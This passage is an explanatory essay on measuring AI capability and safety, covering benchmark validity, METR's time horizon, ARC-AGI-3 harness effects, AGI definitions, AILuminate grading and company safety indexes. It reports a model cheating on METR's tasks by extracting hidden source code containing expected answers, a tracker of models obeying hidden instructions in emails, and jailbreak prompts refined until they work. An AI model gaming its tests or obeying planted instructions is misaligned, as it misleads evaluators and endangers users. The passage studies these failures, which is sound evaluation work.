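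In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of the public hears from experts and discusses a question in small groups with a trained moderator, so that people can learn about the trade-offs before they answer. Alexandrova proposes such polls for the value judgements in mixed claims. Her nearest real example is a consultation between 2010 and 2012, in which the UK's Office for National Statistics published proposed measures of national well-being and asked the public whether anything was missing and whether the balance was right. Alexandrova and Fabian have also worked with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, to define "thriving".

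The British consultation would be only a partial model for the IQB. The statistics office settled many disagreements by including as many items as it practically could, which works for a table of indicators. In an index, every added item takes weight from the others, so people would argue about the weights instead. The online questionnaire was also voluntary, so it had the same weakness as voluntary speed tests. Alexandrova admits that her own proposal would be expensive and might not work. A poll that represented every country the IQB covers would be harder still, but a single country could hold one before adopting a custom version.

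The remaining way is to let each user set the weights. This respects disagreement, and it is easy if Measurement Lab publishes the six activity scores. *Which values should be built into economic measures?* (2019) distinguishes fixed values from "user-assessable" ones and argues that economists have strong reason to build in only the fixed ones. Similarly, a reader who has the six scores can recalculate the index without gaming, so Measurement Lab doesn't have to decide for everyone whether to include it. She can't change the percentile without the underlying results, so Measurement Lab has to choose one carefully or publish scores at several.

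People can manipulate adjustable weights when money or reputation is at stake. A minister who wants to look successful can put nearly all the weight on the activity his country does best, and one who wants a grant can put it on the one his country does worst. Most people will also never change the weights, so what they believe will still depend on the default. A fund therefore needs a single set of weights, and it should fix them before anyone has seen which regions would benefit.

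## Measuring what AI systems can do

If a speed test measures 100 Mb/s, the line can carry 100 Mb/s, at least at that moment and to that server. Test results for AI models need more interpretation. If a model answers 90 of 100 mathematics questions correctly, we know only that it answered those 90, but the claim that it can do mathematics also covers questions that weren't on the test.

Most of the AI models people argue about are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Anyone measuring how "capable" one of them is has to make the same kinds of choices that Measurement Lab made for internet quality.

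### From a test result to an ability

A model can answer a question correctly without having the ability the question is meant to test, for instance because the question and its answer were in the text it learned from. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem with GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because they had already seen some of the originals.

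A model can also lose marks on a benchmark despite having the ability being tested. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a particular format, which can be difficult in itself. Scores also depend on the choice of questions. Problems from a competition that bans calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

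Even with perfect questions, "can" is ambiguous. Suppose a model solves a problem in 3 of 100 attempts. Someone who can easily check every attempt would say the model can solve it, but someone who needs one reliable answer would not. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that for something like a scientific breakthrough, any success rate above zero would be transformative.

### Four levels between the word and the score

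Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend a framework from the social sciences, where researchers have measured contested concepts such as democracy for decades. It has four levels:

1. The background concept is everything people mean by a word.
2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition. It states which observable things will count and how they combine.
3. The instruments are the procedures for getting results, such as scoring rules and instructions for human judges.
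4. The measurements are the results themselves.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every idea of what is demeaning. To systematise it, researchers might choose three groups and a list of linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. They would then define the amount of demeaning text as how many times these patterns occur in total. The instruments would include guidelines for the people who count the patterns, and the measurements would be the totals those people record for a particular set of outputs from a model.

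This resembles the three steps that Bradburn and colleagues described, but Wallach and colleagues put more emphasis on separating arguments about the definition from arguments about the instrument. If somebody objects that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs, the definition needs work, and members of the groups concerned may know best how to improve it. If an audit finds a bug that drops one pattern from the total, the definition may be fine, and a programmer can fix the instrument.

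Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. For instance, the MATH benchmark relates mathematical reasoning to problem-solving, while FrontierMath relates it to what AI could contribute to mathematical research. A school choosing a homework tutor and a university choosing a research assistant would both ask for a model that is "good at maths", but they might need different ones. Some benchmark scores also correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, although that frequency should have nothing to do with reasoning.

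One objection the paper discusses is that current tests work to some extent and everybody uses them. It answers that this is no longer enough now that people use AI systems in so many real settings. That seems right for a hospital choosing a model, but a programmer who only wants to know whether yesterday's change broke something may not need a theory of reasoning. The framework also leaves people to choose between definitions, though it makes that choice visible, as the conditional claims do in the debate about Nagel.

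### How researchers build their benchmarks

To find out how common such problems are, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 of them. GPT-4o mini, itself a language model, screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers went through the rest by hand and kept 445. Each of these articles introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then answered a fixed list of questions about every article, with these results:

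| Feature of the article | Share |
|---|---|
| Defines what it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Uses a contested definition (of those that give one) | 47.8% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The low figure for statistics matters more than it may seem. If one model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 80, the difference could easily be luck. The same percentages on 10,000 questions would be strong evidence that the first model is better at questions of that kind.

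Some of the figures are rough. Pairs of reviewers covered a sample of 46 articles, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Deciding whether a definition is "contested" also takes judgement. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the best known. An article that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a good test, so the review is better evidence about researchers' habits than about how many scores are wrong.

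### METR's time horizon

Most benchmark scores mean little outside their own test. A model that gets 70% on one set of questions may be better or worse than one that gets 40% on another, and a test stops being useful once every new model gets nearly everything right. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, wanted a measure that could cover both very weak and very strong models. For this purpose, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used the time that skilled people need for a task. Their method works like this:

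1. Collect tasks, mostly from software work. The original 170 included picking out a shell script from four file names (3 seconds), writing a program to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes) and making a financial testing tool much faster (8 hours).
2. Time skilled professionals on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length.
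3. Let each model try each task about eight times, and mark every attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark comes from what people achieved.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. Find the length at which the predicted chance is 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve has the form p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and it turns 0 into 50%. When t equals h the bracket is 0, so the chance is 50%. With an invented horizon of 60 minutes, and β set to 0.6 with logarithms to base 2, the curve gives:

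| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

A model with a one-hour horizon fails about half of the test's tasks that take a person an hour, so it can't do everything a person can do in that time. The calculation ignores how long the model itself takes.

Kwa and colleagues found horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). Over that period, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's chart now shows a doubling every four months.

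Two choices have a large effect on the number of hours, and the first is the success rate. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, though they grew at about the same speed. For somebody who plans to hand over work without checking it, the 80% horizon is more useful, as is one for an even higher success rate, but the study had too few tasks to measure horizons above 80% with confidence.

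The other choice is whose time to use. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. A repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could therefore count as a task of 100 minutes to 6 hours. The models' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times but fell short of those based on the maintainers' times, so a model may replace less of an experienced employee's time than its horizon suggests.

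### Does the horizon measure ability?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), a later analysis of METR's results, concludes that the horizon probably measures something real because the trend is so clear.

A reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, supports part of this. They point out that the models' release dates aren't used to calculate their horizons, so the method doesn't build in the rise over time. But a clear trend doesn't show what is rising.

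Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian also checked whether multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. It mostly does, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly get harder for AI as they take people longer. Minutes are therefore not a ratio scale for AI ability, even though they are one for time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

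Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the sample of people who were timed was too small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic. He quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: software scores every task automatically, no task involves interacting with anyone else, and few penalize mistakes. Kwa and colleagues had rated their longer tasks for such "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. This is some evidence that the trend extends beyond tidy tasks, though even METR's messier tasks were scored automatically.

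Companies can use automatic scoring in training by rewarding a model whenever software confirms that its answer is right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warns that progress on other work may not have accelerated in the same way. METR's November 2026 update added longer, more open-ended tasks, such as designing new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

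In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest. He also reports that the horizon on OpenAI's own tasks, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. This is a good reason not to apply a benchmark horizon directly to office work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Employees may also give models harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

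The original tasks are also becoming too short. Most took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks, METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

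### What to do about a model that cheats

In June 2026, the scoring of a few attempts changed a horizon more than most new models do. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with such attempts:

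| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model broke the rules by taking a shortcut. This suits someone who wants software written within the rules, but the score may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to complete the task honestly.

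Counting a run as a success when the model bypasses the intended task breaks the link between the model's time horizon and the time people need for that task. If a person needs eight hours to write a program and the model finds the answer in a badly hidden file, the eight hours don't measure how hard the file was to find. Finding it may take skill, but the task was meant to test programming.

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most for the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the situation to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots.

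METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, it still judged that the model was not far ahead of others. Using other measures is sensible, although some came from the company whose model was being tested. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

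### One model, two scores

A test's set-up can change a score even when nobody cheats. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for this newer model from September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores come from two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra's results also depended on how much reasoning it was set to do:

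| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The run that scored 99.9% with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7% with the Standard harness.

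OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model's 99.9% score as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. Many people then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the older model had used a different harness, called Standard. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

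Whether 62.7% or 99.9% is Astra's real score depends on whether we want to measure the model or the whole system. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because a difference in scores can't come from a difference in harnesses. ARC Prize also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much GPT-5.6 Sol gained from keeping its reasoning and compacting conversations. If customers normally use a model with these features, a test without the features will underestimate what customers can get the model to do.

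No harness tests the model alone, since even the Standard harness lets it keep notes. As with speed tests, the practical solution is to name the harness with each score, as ARC Prize now does, and to compare only scores from the same harness.

Comparisons with people also depend on the set-up. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. That baseline is the median number of actions among players who completed the level, so it excludes people who gave up. In another set-up, Astra could write and run its own programs, which the human players could not do. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

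### What counts as general intelligence

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), even with a score of 99.9%. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world. Other organisations define AGI quite differently.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as matching the range and level of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. It divides these abilities into ten equally weighted domains, including mathematics, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. As in the IQB, strengths can offset weaknesses. A system that was perfect in nine domains but could not store new memories would score 90%, even though a person with that kind of amnesia would struggle to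 keep a job.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, sets a more demanding standard. A system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, needs criteria for deciding whether a forecast came true. For its question on the "first general AI system", a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test against people trying to expose it as a machine, do well on sets of exam and programming questions, and assemble a complicated model car. Its question on "weakly general" AI has easier criteria, including a mathematics exam for school leavers and an old video game.

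These definitions can't simply be ranked from easy to hard. A system that outperformed nearly every lawyer and accountant but couldn't control a robot might meet the Forecasting Research Institute's standard and fail Metaculus's. Another system might assemble the car and pass the exams, as Metaculus requires, but be a mediocre lawyer.

The forecasts differ too. In July 2026, Metaculus forecast weakly general AI for August 2028 and the first general AI system for October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date if AGI arrives before 2100. The experts put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 80%, so someone who held both views would give it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

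The two Metaculus dates probably differ by four years mostly because their definitions of AGI differ, since the same site collected both forecasts from groups of similar size. The further 18 years to the experts' date are harder to explain because the definition, the forecasters and the way the question treats the possibility that AGI never arrives all differ. Researchers could separate these causes by asking the same people to forecast AGI under several definitions. Until then, two people who name 2032 and 2050 may disagree about the future of AI, or only about what counts as AGI.

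### When an index changes its version

Definitions of capability also change within a single index. The company Artificial Analysis combines the results of several tests into an Intelligence Index, which it updated to version 4.3 on 7 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 then led with 53 points each. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. If the version stayed the same, the five extra points come from better results on the same tests. Scores from before 7 September can't be compared with either figure unless Artificial Analysis has recalculated them.

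Invented figures show what can go wrong. Suppose the best model scores 60 on an old version of an index. The company replaces some easy tests with harder ones, and a newer model comes out on top with 55:

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 | 50 |
| Newer model | 62 | 55 |

The older model's score fell from 60 to 50 on the new version, where the newer model scored 55, 5 points better. A reader who compared only the published records, 60 and 55, would wrongly conclude that AI had got worse. Scoring both models on both versions separates the change in scale from the change in ability, just as M-Lab could rescore old months when it revises the IQB.

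The newer model scores higher on both versions, but by 2 points on one and 5 on the other. Lewis thinks this problem affects every measure of AI capability. He argues that none is an interval scale like degrees Celsius, because an extra point on a benchmark could mean a tiny improvement or an enormous one. Benchmarks can therefore often show which model is better, but not whether progress is speeding up.

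### Where the comparison with networks breaks down

Unlike a network cable, an AI model can learn the answers to its test, because developers train it on huge amounts of text that may include the questions. Bean and colleagues expect this to happen even when developers act in good faith. Developers also keep whatever techniques improve scores on a popular benchmark, so models can become better suited to it without having seen its questions. Network companies can also optimize for a speed test, as Goodhart's law would predict, but testers can usually run the same test at a new time or to a new server without redesigning it. AI researchers have to keep some questions secret or generate new ones, because a benchmark can lose its value once its questions are public.

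Measures of AI capability also aren't based on agreed physical quantities. People who disagree about the weights in the IQB can still agree that a message took 60 ms, and researchers can check a speed test on a line whose capacity they have set. Nobody can set a model's reasoning ability to a known value and check benchmarks against it. Nguyen and Fithian make a similar point when they contrast METR's chart with the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The vertical axis of METR's chart shows a statistical estimate, which better statistics can change.

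METR tries to get around this by using human time, a unit from outside AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index does without such a unit and instead combines many benchmarks statistically. This lets it cover more kinds of ability, but Nguyen and Fithian note that its scores are harder to interpret. Most people have some idea of what a four-hour task is, but few know what a score of 150 would mean for their work.

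METR has also tried measuring AI capability in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the same money. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Dollars are as easy to understand as hours, but this figure depends on an assumed wage of $150 an hour and on how far people had already improved the program. Doubling the wage would make the AI look more cost-effective even if its capability stayed the same.

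## Measuring whether AI systems are safe

A model that can find security flaws in software can help the software's developer fix them or help a thief exploit them. Its capability is the same in both cases, so a capability score alone isn't enough to determine whether the model is safe. Safety also depends on who uses the model, what it can control and what people count as harm.

### Safe for whom, and against what?

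People mean different things when they ask whether an AI system is safe. A parent may want to know that a chatbot won't encourage a teenager to harm himself. A bank may want to know that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, won't obey malicious instructions hidden in an email. A government may worry about biological weapons, and some researchers may worry mainly about people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. "Safe" is a thick concept like "quality", because calling something safe means both that harm is unlikely and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

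The best model for one of these people may not be the best for another. The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of such risks in December, with 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least on its tasks, in 0.8% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was best at resisting hidden instructions, which took control of it within 15 attacks in 2.3% of cases. A bank that lets an agent read emails from strangers should probably care more about the second figure.

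The same answer can also be harmless or harmful depending on what somebody does with it. DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI built with a US government centre, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used either way. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's research lead gives the example of a process for synthesising a protein, which could produce a good material or a bad one. The models often identified a question's dangerous use but answered it anyway. Whether answering was a mistake depends on how many honest chemists a refusal would have hindered.

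tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026) warns that a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hausa. The tests came without results for any model, so they don't yet show how often this happens. AIM Intelligence (2026), which sells safety tools, points out that a model may also refuse a question without detecting the risk in it, and so look safe by coincidence.

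### What a test without failures shows

A single test can show that a model is able to prove a difficult theorem, but not that it will always refuse a dangerous request. Serious failures may be rare, so a short test can easily miss them.

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time, we solve:

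(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n:

| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% bound | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
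| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 250 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the 0.3% bound, or even zero, but a clean record on 1,000 prompts can't show that. An internet connection that loses 0.3% of its packets can still be excellent, because software resends most lost packets. But 0.3% may be far too high a rate for giving out working guides to weapons, because nobody can take a guide back once someone has it.

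The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A test of 1,000 prompts might consist of 100 questions, each in ten wordings. If a model treats all ten wordings alike, the test has only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%. Real conversations can also be longer than the test prompts, or involve tools and documents that the test leaves out.

Attackers are a bigger problem because they keep changing a prompt until it works, rather than picking prompts at random. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. A low failure rate on the original prompts would be weak evidence of how a model handles the improved ones. This is why *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026)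 warns that a model that withstands all of the leaderboard's standard attacks is not necessarily secure.

### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics. MLCommons (2025) added French in version 1.1, but MLCommons still presents the safety test as version 1.0 on its website, next to a draft of a separate test for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The safety test has four steps:

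1. Send the chatbot 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards.
2. Have a panel of language models mark each answer as violating the rules or not.
3. Calculate the percentage of violating answers.
4. Turn it into a grade, mostly by comparing it with the percentage for a reference system.

Choosing the hazards already involves value judgements. The list has five physical hazards (violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass harm), five non-physical hazards (intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate and privacy), and two that count only in some contexts (sexual content and specialised advice). Somebody testing an app for adults, for example, can leave out sexual content. Bias isn't on the list. Ghosh and colleagues admit that the prompts and rules follow American cultural norms and that there was no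 public comment period, so the benchmark could involve what Alexandrova calls imposition.

The detailed rules also involve judgements. Judges pass an answer that gives medical, legal or financial advice if it includes a disclaimer and fail it if it doesn't, whether or not the advice is correct. A chatbot can therefore pass after recommending a harmful dose. Ignoring correctness makes answers much easier to mark, but a patient would probably care more about whether the dose is right than whether the answer includes a disclaimer.

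Ghosh and colleagues based their prompts on two imagined users. The "naive" user asks for something harmful directly, while the "knowledgeable" user adds a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Neither is an expert who adapts to the model's replies. Each prompt also stands alone, so the test can't detect harm that develops over a long conversation.

Using 1,000 prompts for each of the 12 hazards gives them equal weight in the overall grade. Suppose one chatbot helps with 50 of the weapons prompts and another gives advice without a disclaimer 50 times. If they make no other mistakes, both violate the rules in 50 of 12,000 answers, or 0.42%, and get the same overall grade. The separate grades for each hazard would show the difference.

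### The judges and the reference system

MLCommons uses several models to assess whether an answer breaks the rules, so no single company's model determines the result. It keeps the models' identities secret so that developers can't train a chatbot to score well with them. MLCommons trained some of these models on examples labelled by people. Three people rated each answer, and the majority vote set the label.

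MLCommons tuned the jury to avoid passing harmful answers, at the cost of wrongly failing many safe ones. This is a judgement about inductive risk, and a reasonable one if missing a dangerous answer is worse than a false alarm. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the grades hardly suffer, because the reference system faces the same strict jury. But false alarms make systems look more alike. Suppose the reference system really violates the rules in 20 of 1,000 answers, and the jury also fails 3% of everybody's safe answers:

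| Real violations per 1,000 | Ratio to the reference | Violations the jury finds | Ratio the jury finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 (Very Good) | 40 | 0.8 (Good) |
| 20 | 1 (Good) | 49 | 1 (Good) |
| 60 | 3 (Poor) | 88 | 1.8 (Fair) |

The strict jury makes the safest system look worse and the least safe one look better. Real error rates may be lower than in this example, but the effect goes in the same direction whenever the jury marks safe answers as failures.

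The grades work like this:

| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | at most half the reference system's rate |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times that rate |
| Fair | from 1.5 to just under 3 times that rate |
| Poor | at least 3 times that rate |

MLCommons sets the reference rate by taking the two best-scoring systems among those that are fairly small and that anyone can download, and using the worse of their scores. "Good" means about as safe as the best of these systems, and MLCommons describes it as "a competitive level of safety" for the present state of the art. If the reference system gave harmful answers 10% of the time, a chatbot that did so 14% of the time would still be "Good".

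Relative grades help a company choose among today's chatbots. They also push developers to keep improving, since an unchanged chatbot with 1.2% violations drops from "Good" to "Fair" when the reference rate falls from 2% to 0.6%. But someone deciding whether to use a chatbot at all, for instance on a helpline for people in crisis, needs to know how often it does harm.

Only "Excellent" is an absolute grade, and 1,000 prompts are too few to confirm it for an individual hazard. A chatbot with no violations on those prompts gets "Excellent", but by the rule of three its true violation rate could be as high as 0.3%, three times the grade's 0.1% limit.

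The score also doesn't count needless refusals. A chatbot that refused every prompt would have no violations, but it would be useless. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each malicious prompt with a harmless one and reports two separate scores, one for harmful answers and one for needless refusals. Buyers are left to decide how many refusals they will accept for a given reduction in harm.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models got "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in standard use, and that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. The grade helps show how safely a model responds to ordinary and mildly devious users, but it is not a grade for safety in general. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that no evaluation can guarantee general safety.

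### Grading companies instead of models

Some risks depend on what a company does before and after anyone tests its model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) therefore grades nine companies on 37 indicators, such as how they protect whistleblowers, whether outsiders test their models before release, and whether they have a credible plan for controlling much more capable systems. Seven experts read the evidence and gave each company grades in up to six domains. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the domain grades for each company.

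Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades don't measure how safely the companies' models behave, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also points out. Only four indicators are benchmark results for models, and they belong to a domain of nine. If an expert weighted those nine equally, the four would make up about 7% of the overall grade (4/9 of 1/6). Mistral came last, but a company with poor safety policies and a weak model might do less damage than one with better policies and a very powerful model.

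The experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. This lets them use their knowledge, but two experts who agree on every fact can give different grades. Readers also can't recalculate the result with other weights. Some indicators are openly political. One counts whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Someone who opposes such a ban wouldn't count that endorsement in the company's favour.

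Converting scores to letter grades can make small differences look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C because it scored 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. Anthropic scored 2.66, just below the 2.7 needed for a B−. The institute also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, so part of any change since the previous edition may come from the change in what the score measures.

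The index's main weakness is that the Future of Life Institute can't check what companies say about themselves. A company may get a low grade because it does little or because it publishes little. Still, the index can show things that AILuminate or any other set of prompts can't. For example, it reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits.

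### When a safety score rises with capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues gave a different reason to distrust safety scores. They checked whether dozens of chat models' results on safety benchmarks correlated with the models' general capability and with the computing power used to train them. Many of the correlations were high, so a developer could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety, which is what the title refers to.

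This is a test for discriminant evidence, like asking whether the IQB measures anything besides national wealth. If a safety benchmark correlates at 0.9 with capability, the two share 81% of their variation, which leaves little for anything safety research adds. *Safetywashing* acknowledges that a low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good. Random scores, for example, would also be uncorrelated with capability.

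One objection is that capability can make a model safer. A model that knows more chemistry may notice that an innocent-looking question is dangerous, and this protects people however the model learned to do it. The objection is right, but Ren and colleagues were interested in what safety research should work on, and it makes sense to concentrate on problems that won't disappear as models become more capable.

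Another objection is that a correlation across models doesn't show what caused the scores. Rich companies may spend more on both capability and safety training, so a benchmark could measure the effect of safety training accurately and still correlate with capability. Researchers could test this by giving one model extra safety training, keeping its capability as constant as possible, and checking whether the score changes.

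Later work suggests that general capability doesn't fully explain safety scores. Stanford HAI describes recent studies in which training for one goal, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made models worse at others. If all these scores just reflected capability, they would tend to rise together. Different companies' models also rank first for different hazards on Gray Swan's benchmarks. Ren and colleagues' check is still worth running on every new safety benchmark, because it takes little effort and can expose a misleading claim.

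### Thresholds that create duties

For the most serious dangers, developers and lawmakers set thresholds that require someone to act when a model reaches them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model separately for each kind of danger. Roughly, a model is rated "High" if it makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it opens up new ones. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as rating GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement.

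Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significantly helping people with basic technical training make known types of weapon. CB-2 covers helping to make new types that could do much more damage than past catastrophes.

"Significant" is vague. If using a model raises the share of people who complete a harmless practice task from 2% to 4%, their chance of success doubles but rises by only two percentage points. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk, and OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable. Numbers would make it harder for a company to reinterpret a threshold just before a release, though someone would still have to justify the numbers chosen.

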